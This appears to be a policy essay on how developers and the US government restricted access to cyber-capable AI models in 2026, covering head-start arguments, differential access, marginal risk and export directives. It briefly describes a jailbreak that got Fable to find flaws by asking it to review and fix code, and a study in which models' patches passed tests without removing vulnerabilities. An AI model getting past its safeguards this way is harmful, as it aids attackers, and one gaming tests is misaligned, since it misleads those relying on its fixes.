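A simple example shows how access affects the race between attacker and defender. Suppose each attempt at a step before a strike or a patch release succeeds half the time. On average, the attacker first strikes in round 5 and the patch comes out in round 7. Now suppose a new model makes every step succeed at the first attempt. If both sides have it, the attacker strikes in round 3 and the patch comes out in round 4, so the attacker still wins. If only the defender has it, the patch comes out in round 4, while the attacker still first strikes in round 5 on average.

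Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from a gap between their abilities and attackers', but not from both rising together. Giving defenders early access opens such a gap, while releasing the model publicly or withholding it from everyone does not. The developer must then weigh the benefit of early access against the revenue it loses by waiting. However, the researchers' estimates of each side's abilities came from a panel of language models. Their game-theoretic analysis also includes only one defender, so it cannot show which defenders should get access first, and it assumes that the attacker stays a generation behind during the head start.

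### How soon others catch up

In June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

By some measures, another developer already had a comparable model. On April 30, just over three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the UK AI Security Institute published results for that model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that it scored 71.4% on expert-level security tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The model also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Mythos Preview.

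The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building working exploits. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) reports scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That lead lasted less than three months. On June 26, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described its new model as competitive with Mythos Preview on the same test while using about a third of the output tokens.

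Anthropic's supporters can reply that a rival model ends the head start only if attackers can use it freely, and OpenAI put filters on its models too. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues, however, that much of the ability lies in the harness, the software that directs a model's work and checks its results. In the paper's experiment, a system with a carefully built harness and human assistance found all nine target flaws, while the autonomous version found none. Building the harness took months and expert knowledge, which suggests that restricting the model would still hold back a typical attacker. But states and organised criminals can hire experts, and anyone can reuse a published harness. The paper accepts that restrictions delay particular attacks on particular products.

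The second premise therefore supports a short head start against less skilled attackers better than a long one against governments.

### What defenders can do with the time

Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the programme's first weeks. Landolt and colleagues note that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities.

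Finding flaws is only useful if people can repair them. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved to checking, disclosing and patching, and a surge in reports could slow repairs. Mosk found no sign of this when he compared large technology firms in Glasswing with Chinese and Russian firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the fixes, so the result is evidence that software makers used their early access, but weaker evidence of how many machines became safer.

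These were also some of the world's richest software companies, with staff that volunteer maintainers lack.

### Whether safeguards are good enough

Anthropic said in June that general release would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Later that month it had to defend this position because it had since released Fable 5, the public version of the Mythos model. Marcus mocked the change in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, writing that two months after calling the model too dangerous, Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" and sold it to anyone who could pay.

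The two positions are compatible because Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. Fable 5's blanket block on dual-use security work may be strong, but it is not precise. The CyberDualEval results suggest that precision was a real problem. Until someone solves it, a developer can release the rest of a model's abilities and limit the security ones to people it has vetted.

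But under this defence, inadequate filters justify withholding only a model's security abilities, not the whole model, unless blunt filters are easy to get around.

### Choosing who goes first

By June 2025, researchers had developed a general theory of decisions about access, called *differential access*. Under this approach, developers should decide who gets which abilities so as to give defenders an advantage. That includes looking for defenders who should have a model as well as attackers who should not.

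The developer first rates the model's skill in each area of security. One suitable scale, from the UK AI Security Institute, runs from 0 for no skill to 6 for the skill of a well-resourced state. The highest score in any area stands in for the model's risk, which is much harder to measure directly. The developer then chooses one of three approaches, or a blend of them:

| Approach | Suited to | What the developer does |
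|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk abilities | Opens the model widely, possibly as open weights, and helps defenders adopt it |
| Manage access | Medium-risk abilities | Vets users and gives more trusted groups more freedom |
| Deny by default | The highest-risk abilities | Admits a few defenders, or runs the model on their behalf |

Even a policy of denying access by default normally lets some defenders use the model. If nobody could use it for defence, an attacker who stole it or built an equivalent would face organisations that had never prepared for it.

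Developers compare possible users by maturity, which is how well and how securely they could use the tool, and criticality, which is how much harm an attack on them would cause. Makers of operating systems and major security products rank high on both, so they come first. A water utility may be critical but lack the staff to run an advanced model, so it may gain more from a supplier that uses the model for it. An independent researcher is a less critical target but can improve software that many people use. The tool should also suit the user's work. For example, a model that excels at finding unknown flaws helps a software maker more than a power company's emergency response team.

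Glasswing comes closest to denial by default, and OpenAI's levels are a form of managed access. Anthropic's emphasis on widely used software makes sense because one repair in an operating system protects every customer who installs it, including those who could never qualify for access.

Choosing participants by how critical their software is still leaves some people out. Mosk warns that the restricted release creates a difference in software security between countries, because firms in China and Russia cannot join, and repairs to American products do not fix the code those firms write. He also found that some outsiders benefited. Independent researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. These researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, but its use elsewhere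 shifted their work towards software it had not been used on.

### How OpenAI's reasons differ

In April, OpenAI opened GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of people, an approach that Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* calls the opposite of Anthropic's. A month later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. ChatAI's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5-Cyber Amid Growing AI Cybersecurity Race* quotes the company as wanting "a smaller set of partners" to study advanced work that might need special access. GPT-5.5-Cyber was mostly a more permissive GPT-5.5, so OpenAI was restricting access to a version that refused fewer requests, whereas Anthropic had restricted access to the underlying capability.

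OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its next leading model, to a small group of partners in June at the US government's request, and planned a general release within weeks. OpenAI said the model did not cross the "Cyber Critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing dangerous abilities. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete attack by itself. Anthropic, by contrast, had reported that Mythos Preview linked four flaws into an attack that broke out of a browser's protective layers.

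OpenAI chose a phased release with stronger safeguards even though the model was below the threshold. It cited the size of the improvement over earlier models and said that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. The preview would also test whether legitimate users could work without too many interruptions. Before launch, OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for ways around the safeguards.

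Anthropic justified limiting the release of Mythos Preview by citing attacks it had seen the model carry out, while OpenAI justified limiting Sol's release by citing what its tests might have missed. OpenAI's concern is easier to address, because a few weeks of supervised use can reduce uncertainty, but it is also harder for outsiders to challenge, because some uncertainty always remains.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing. Anthropic implied in June that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate when it stated that no developer had adequate ones. OpenAI also objected to government-controlled access as a lasting arrangement, saying it keeps the best tools from defenders and others who need them. The two companies moved closer in September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress.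 Altman agreed within hours, according to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026).

### Marketing, or a shortage of computing power

Altman's charge closely resembles one that critics made against OpenAI over GPT-2 in 2019. A company that calls its product too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful that product is. Marcus points out that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the Mythos announcement. Trent says that existential risk serves as marketing for the company and that slowing frontier AI development "functions like a moat", protecting the leaders from competitors.

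Investors may have rewarded restraint on at least one occasion. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose about 7% on November 30 after Amodei announced a delay in training its next model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the same weekend, so it is hard to know what investors were responding to.

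The other suspicion is that Anthropic lacked the capacity to serve the model to everyone in April. *Anthropic’s Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk* notes that the company was struggling to supply existing customers and had capped their use of Claude. The price fits this explanation because it suggests the model was expensive to run. Glasswing partners paid five times as much per input token as OpenAI later charged for GPT-5.6 Sol, and about four times as much per output token. OpenAI openly acknowledged a similar limit when it said it would restrict an especially fast version of Sol to selected customers while it expanded capacity.

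Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation that would benefit it. In September he answered that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice.

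Altman's own warnings about AI make it awkward for him to dismiss Anthropic's as salesmanship. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* notes that in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023, he and Amodei both signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Such fears can be both sincere and useful in business.

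The companies' behaviour is better evidence of their motives than their statements, because different motives would lead to different behaviour. If computing power were the main constraint, Anthropic would limit how much people used the model and relax the limit as new machines arrived. It would have little reason to restrict what they used it for. By June it was offering Fable 5 to the public while blocking security work, so a shortage cannot explain that continuing restriction, though it may have contributed to the decision in April. Anthropic also gave Glasswing partners free credits, which would be odd if its only concern were saving capacity.

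Marketing is harder to rule out as a motive. A company interested mainly in publicity would announce restrictions loudly and drop them when a competitor released something similar, whether or not its safeguards had improved. A company concerned with safety would make sacrifices that attract little attention, such as moving staff off product work, and would let outsiders check its claims. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The clearest test would be whether Anthropic kept a restriction while losing customers to a rival.

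Knowing why a company restricted access would not strengthen or weaken the five-step argument. A company can profit from a restriction that also protects people, and a sincere company can misjudge how long its lead will last.

### Amodei's pause in November 2026

In his November essay, Amodei applies the premise about safeguards to models beyond Mythos. He discloses that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, and had delayed some launches, until it could improve its misuse filters. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), he says the company found that the filters did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require.

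Johnson's report conflates this pause with a separate decision by Anthropic to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The training delay was meant to better protect its models from theft and to improve alignment, getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The release pause has no fixed end date and depends on the filters. It covers general release, so Anthropic can still give vetted defenders access in the meantime.

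Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on developers' choices. For instance, whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack depends on its safeguards and how the developer tests them. In his September essay, he argued that AI's abilities were improving so fast that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up. He favors slowing down over a complete halt, because a halt might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deprive the world of the technology's benefits.

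Anthropic can pause only its own releases, and it expects other companies to have comparable models soon. To address this, Amodei wants legislation that would bind the whole industry. He also believes other companies will copy visible restraint voluntarily, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in adopting it.

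He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because he believes Anthropic's standards are still far too low and that a company can set an example while in second place.

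## The case for wider access

Mowshowitz would like Anthropic to be stricter. Other critics think the limits on security models already shut out too many defenders, though they disagree about the remedy.

Some advocates of wider access want developers to approve more users. In April, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie argued in Schneier on Security for broader, still structured access for academics and for specialists in fields such as medical devices, but did not ask for general release. Others object mainly to the cost. A third group favours open weights, which defenders can run on their own machines without anyone's permission. A developer gives up control of the model if it publishes the weights, but not if it approves more users or cuts its prices.

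### Defenders who have to wait

Access restrictions delay small firms, volunteer maintainers and hospitals that follow the rules and wait for approval. A capable attacker can get around the restrictions by hiring experts, stealing an approved account or using another model.

Schneier and Lie add that Glasswing may leave out the defenders who most need help. Language models work best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects, and Glasswing's members make much of that software. The models are weaker on hospital devices, industrial controls and regional banks' systems. An attacker who knows one of those fields well could supply the expertise the model lacks, while Anthropic's engineers do not have the specialised knowledge to check such systems first. The people who would suffer from an attack on a hospital had no say in whom Anthropic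 chose to protect.

Governments also had to wait for access. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's core group consisted of 12 US companies and that European authorities could see almost nothing of the model. Euro-area finance ministers met to discuss their lack of access, according to The Next Web. Even CISA, the US government's main cybersecurity agency, did not have the model (AlterNet's *Top government cybersecurity agency 'left behind' with no access to key software*). The White House was partly responsible, because it spent weeks blocking Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI was quicker to offer its own new model to the European Commission. By June 1, Anthropic was preparing to admit the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider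 Release* (2026)).

The usual reply is that access alone would not help many of these organisations. Towns, schools and utilities often lack basic protections, and Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* reports that they probably could not afford to fix everything a model like Mythos found. Finding new flaws may not be the priority for small companies. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) cites Verizon figures in which only about a quarter of attacks on firms with fewer than 1,000 employees exploited a vulnerability, so a model that finds flaws would do little about the rest.

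Maintainers can also benefit from a model that someone else runs. In a pilot project, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. Wolf and Cochran describe the project in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies, removes duplicate findings and sends maintainers reports and patches in batches. By late June it had processed over 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026).

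This reply works better for a volunteer maintainer than for a hospital with unusual equipment. Large companies have a reason to repair open-source code they use, but few have a reason to examine one hospital's devices.

### Marginal risk

Advocates of wider access also question how much protection a restriction provides. They argue that the relevant measure is *marginal risk*, the harm a model adds to what attackers could already do with substitutes. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed the idea into a method for assessing open-weight models, following an earlier policy brief that *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* summarises. The method has six steps. Kapoor and colleagues tried it on several kinds of misuse, including the automated search for software flaws:

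| Step | Their answer for automated flaw-finding in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states search software for flaws automatically |
| Assess the existing risk | Attackers already have fuzzers and free attack tools, and need only one flaw that works |
| Assess existing defences | Defenders can run the same tools first, use several layers of protection and pay outsiders for reports |
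| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding at this with an open-weight model |
| Ask how easily defenders can respond | They can use the models too, and have better access to their own systems |
| State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models do not greatly change the balance |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded that open models added little risk beyond existing tools in automated vulnerability detection. The added risk was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these much easier to produce and defences were poor. The paper also found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse were incomplete, so those studies could not show by themselves that open models added risk.

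The conclusion about flaw-finding is now old, and it did not cover models as good at writing exploits as Mythos Preview. It also depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, which a head start is meant to give them. Anthropic could therefore cite the same analysis to support restriction. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their method is not a complete rule for release decisions, because it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits or account for the downsides of withholding a model.

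The method is still useful because both sides must name the substitute and the attacker. In an invented example, a government agency can exploit 80 of 100 known flaws with its current tools and 90 with a new model, while an amateur can exploit 2 without the model and 40 with it. The model adds 10 flaws for the agency and 38 for the amateur, which illustrates why evidence that states have good substitutes does not show how much the model would help anyone else.

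The argument that Mythos adds little risk can also weaken the case for wider access. If existing models are nearly as useful to attackers as Mythos, they may be nearly as useful to defenders without access, who would then have lost little by waiting. Advocates who claim both that Mythos adds little danger and that defenders badly need it must show that attackers and defenders need different abilities.

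### AISLE and the system around the model

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, divides security work into five tasks: scanning a large body of code for places worth examining, spotting a flaw, checking that it is real, writing a patch, and building an exploit. He argues that a model's size and price are poor guides to its skill at each task, and that the lasting advantage lies in the system around the model, which chooses where to look, gives the model the right context, discards false alarms, and turns a finding into a patch that a maintainer will accept.

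Fort argues for searching all the code with cheap, adequate models instead of guessing where to use a stronger one. For the same money, a cheap model can examine far more code, and a good system can catch many of its mistakes. His tests support this only in part, because he showed small models the vulnerable function instead of making them search for it. He concedes that Mythos may be well ahead at building exploits, but thinks defenders need to do that less often than they need to find and fix flaws.

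AISLE sells such a system, so it benefits if customers believe they do not need Mythos. However, Fort's view has some independent support. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar et al., 2026) describes a system, built at the National University of Singapore, that makes a language model write down its assumptions. Whenever the model judges a piece of code to be safe, it adds a check to the program for the conditions that judgment depends on. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that make the check fail. In a program for GPS receivers, for example, the model assumed that the number of visible satellites would never exceed the 184 places reserved for them. A malicious message could give the number as 256, which would make the program read past the end of its list.

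Code-Augur found 100 flaws in two sets of test programs when it ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. Claude Code found 80 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model. Code-Augur more than made up for any weakness in DeepSeek, but the model still mattered, since Code-Augur found 117 flaws with Sonnet. Luo and colleagues did not have Mythos available for comparison.

Fort also prefers systems that customers own because a government order could take away a defence built on one American company. In June, after the US government's directive cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos, Fort recalled in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* having warned NATO officials of this three weeks earlier. AISLE's *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI* adds that the provider of a hosted model may store or review a customer's confidential code. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, from the German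 Marshall Fund, a think tank, also says that defenders benefit only if their access is reliable.

Fort's division of the tasks can support either side of the debate over access. If existing models can find flaws well enough, AISLE's customers can protect themselves without Mythos. But if Mythos's main advantage is in building exploits, restricting it withholds the ability that attackers want most and many defenders don't need.

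### A lasting advantage for a few companies

Early access may also make strong companies stronger. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank in Glasswing's first group, according to S&P Global. A company with early access can repair its systems and learn to use the new tools before its competitors do. Many members of Athena also take part in Glasswing or in OpenAI's Daybreak, so some of the companies that have the restricted models also do much of the repair work for everyone else. Fort objects to having a single provider control access to an important means of defence.

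High prices could have the same effect even without vetting. Trent Brunson of the security company Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might unknowingly spend $50,000 to $75,000 scanning its code with Claude and get only trivial findings. Trail of Bits offers an open-source alternative, so Brunson has an interest here too.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights reduce concentration because many more companies can adapt a model and build products on it. But open weights do not make the market for AI chips more competitive, and training a leading model remains too expensive for most companies. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that when everyone relies on the same model, its failures affect everyone. In security, defenders who all scan with Mythos could all miss the same flaw.

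Supporters of restriction can answer that members' patches also protect outsiders, that Glasswing grew within two months and that both developers subsidise some users. If substitutes arrive within a year, as Anthropic expects, an advantage from one model should be brief. It lasts only if the same companies also get later models first. Anthropic's November pause makes this more plausible, because vetted defenders can still get new models during the pause. Admitting different organisations each time, or more small ones, would reduce the problem without open weights.

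### Research without the model

Researchers need access to a model to measure its weaknesses or build defences on it. Luo and colleagues present Code-Augur as an alternative for those who lack that access, since Mythos was restricted and Fable's filters blocked security research. They used Sonnet and DeepSeek rather than trying to bypass either restriction, and found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used open-source projects, as well as one in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos had already reported.

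Their success also shows that useful defensive research was possible despite the restriction. But the restriction kept them from testing how much better their method would work with a stronger model, and other researchers would need to know that before adopting it.

Some research requires access to a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues mention studies of how a model works internally, which researchers cannot do by sending it requests. They also point out that companies often retire hosted models, and nobody can then repeat experiments on them. A downloaded copy remains available, and researchers can test it without a host's filters affecting the results.

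Developers reply that researchers can apply for access, and some have done so productively. For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet used the verified-access programmes of Anthropic and OpenAI to test how well Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 repair six serious vulnerabilities. Both models had a low success rate, often fixing only some of the vulnerable code or adding a safeguard that passed the tests without removing the cause. Approved users can therefore publish findings that embarrass the developer.

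But Mierczuk and colleagues work at 1Password, an established security company, and neither model was the developer's most restricted one. Students and independent researchers have a harder time getting approval. Schneier and Lie's proposal for funded academic access addresses that problem, though it would not help researchers who need the model weights.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US government had earlier tried the opposite policy. From 2023 to 2025 its defence research agency, DARPA, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. To compete in the final and accept prizes, teams had to agree to publish their systems as open source. DARPA (2024) wanted this requirement to make the systems available sooner.

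In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems searched open-source programs into which the organisers had inserted flaws. Together the systems found 54 of the 63 artificial flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws. Four teams published their systems that day, and the other three did so later.

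More than half a year later, hardly anyone outside the original teams could use the seven finalist systems. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven depended on the cloud computing setup that the organisers had provided and then shut down. The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines. A few teams had released versions or instructions for running their systems locally, but it was still hard to combine the best part of one system with another. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which also studied the finalists, found that the techniques worked but were similarly hard to integrate into a reliable whole.

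Chin and colleagues, some of whom belong to the winning team, built a common framework called OSS-CRS that runs such systems on an ordinary machine. They moved Atlantis to it and found 10 new bugs in eight projects. In April 2026, the Open Source Security Foundation took on the framework (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*).

The systems did useful work, but mostly when run by the people who had built them. DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to apply their systems to important software, and by March 2026 it had paid out $830,000 for 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that the team behind one system, FuzzingBrain, later found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers had patched 36. Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 in 16 projects.

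Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take part. Theori, which finished third and now sells its system, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that some operators did not understand how the tools would fit their equipment, some trusted their own staff to manage, and others could not get permission. The main success in healthcare was a project by Trail of Bits and the US health department to examine medical devices, for which Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system.

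Publishing the systems removed the legal barrier and the licence fee, but left the need for experts, computing power and willing customers. This supports the reply that access alone does little for a hospital. It is weaker evidence about danger, because the same obstacles would have held back unskilled attackers. DARPA did not require anyone to publish a leading model. The teams used models from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, each with tens of thousands of dollars in credits. Those companies kept control of their models, so open weights would go further than publishing the systems did.

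### Casual attackers and permanent copies

The main objection to wide release is that a model that does all the work would most help casual attackers, who can't build or buy a substitute for Mythos as governments and organised gangs can. Luo and colleagues, who want capable tools to be widely available, acknowledge that people with little or no expertise can already use AI agents to quickly find new flaws in open-source code.

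Advocates can answer that these people already have open-weight models, which completed most of the risky CyberDualEval tasks that researchers could check. Releasing a model of similar ability therefore adds less risk. The argument is much weaker for a model that is well ahead, especially at turning flaws into working attacks.

A developer also cannot recall such a model's weights if publishing them turns out to be a mistake. If it waits, it can still publish later. Waiting can do permanent harm too, since an organisation attacked in the meantime may never recover its data, but the developer can limit this harm by giving more defenders access while it waits.

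Fort is attracted by the same permanence that worries a developer, because a government or company cannot switch off a model that defenders run themselves. It also cannot switch off a copy that attackers run.

The objection is much weaker against approving more users, because the developer can vet them, although each new account is another that a thief could steal. A price cut is an intermediate case. It helps small defenders, but it also makes the model cheaper for casual attackers unless the developer checks who is buying access.

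## The case for governments deciding on release

Most people who want tighter or looser limits on security models assume the developer will set them, but some think a government should, mainly because a bad release harms people outside the company. Criminals might use a model to attack a hospital that never bought anything from the developer. Meanwhile, the developer earns money from the customers it admits and falls behind competitors while it waits. Even an honest company in that position is likely to give its own losses more weight than a stranger's.

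Several members of Congress argue against leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. "No industry gets to police itself," says Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her Republican colleague Celeste Maloy wants companies to show that they have done the necessary work before a system is widely used, with outsiders checking that work. Senator Adam Schiff, another California Democrat, draws a lesson from social media in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), writing that Congress left those companies to regulate themselves and failed.

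Governments may also know things that a developer does not. An intelligence agency might have learned that a foreign group is already inside a power company's network and lacks only a working exploit for one kind of controller. The agency could not tell the developer this without endangering its source, but it could ask the developer to delay the release. But intelligence agencies also have interests of their own. The US National Security Agency (NSA) both protects American computers and breaks into foreign ones, so it has a use for a powerful tool that others lack.

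Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should start building oversight institutions before the most dangerous abilities exist. They think a dual-use technology with serious implications for national security will inevitably need some government oversight, and that competent institutions take years to build. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for frontier AI, argues that a rule requiring models to pass a government test before release is only as strong as the agency's capacity to test every new model. It thinks that, with roughly five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

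### The order and the directive

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary review of AI models. It gave officials 60 days to design a classified test of the models' cyber abilities and a framework for working with developers. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The review therefore comes before even a gated release like Glasswing.

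The order also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This supports the case for public control, since a government can help defenders whom a company has little commercial reason to serve. But the White House had earlier spent weeks blocking Anthropic's plan to admit more organisations to Glasswing.

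Section 3(c) of the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that this ended talk in Washington of "an FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that must approve new drugs before sale. Yet the order also created the basis for such a system, a government test that could measure when a model had become dangerous.

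The Commerce Department acted before that test existed. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had launched days earlier. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for everyone, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. It presumably had no quick way to tell which users were American. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

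The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that Commerce most likely relied on a 2018 export control law that lets the department tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never used one to bar every foreigner from access to a product.

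Export law was also hard to apply to a hosted model, whose users receive its answers but not its weights. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But a model's future answers do not exist yet, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that Commerce's export bureau has said potential access to controlled technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule containing the category that would have covered model weights.

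### The evidence against Fable

Officials told Anthropic they were acting because of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The letter gave no details, and according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique mainly involved asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that a report it believed to be the basis of the directive showed abilities that GPT-5.5 also had.

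A defender might make such a request every day, but an attacker could use the answer too. Fable was supposed to block dual-use work for everybody, so the safeguard had probably failed in at least this case. The dispute was over how much this mattered. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which works only in specific circumstances, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had worked with Anthropic for thousands of hours to attack Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic conceded that somebody would probably find one eventually.

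Amazon, Anthropic's main backer in cloud computing, had also done research on Fable. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who formerly ran security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of that research. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that he found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the directive. Stamos is also chief product officer of Corridor, an AI security company. His conclusion is about what Amazon found, so it doesn't rule out that a more persistent attacker would have got further.

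The White House said little of substance when OpenAI and Anthropic announced new limits on June 26, only that it was continuing to work with the leading AI companies on the challenges of fast-growing technology. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, came closer to a defence. He blamed Amodei for alarming Washington in April by effectively announcing a "cyber weapon", though he granted the warning some truth. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, similarly argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

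This explains why officials were worried about the Mythos family of models, but it isn't evidence that Fable's safeguards were too weak. The government may have had classified evidence that they were, but outsiders can't tell whether it had a strong case, a weak one, or a grudge. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a policy expert who briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the June directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

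### Partial returns and an approved customer list

On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. Restoring the version with weaker safeguards first would make sense if officials distrusted Fable's filters, since filters matter less when the users are vetted.

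The same day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the administration had approved them. OpenAI said, more mildly, that it had shared the participants' names with the government. That wording doesn't make clear whether the government could veto customers or was told their names as a courtesy.

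OpenAI had also given its own safety reasons for a phased release, but Altman wrote that the company had been planning an open launch and called the change "bad news". It therefore appears that OpenAI would have released Sol to the public that day if the government had not made its request.

On June 30, Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls on both of its models and that it would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). The public had been without Fable for almost three weeks. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

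### What the developers objected to

OpenAI cooperated with the preview but said this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default".

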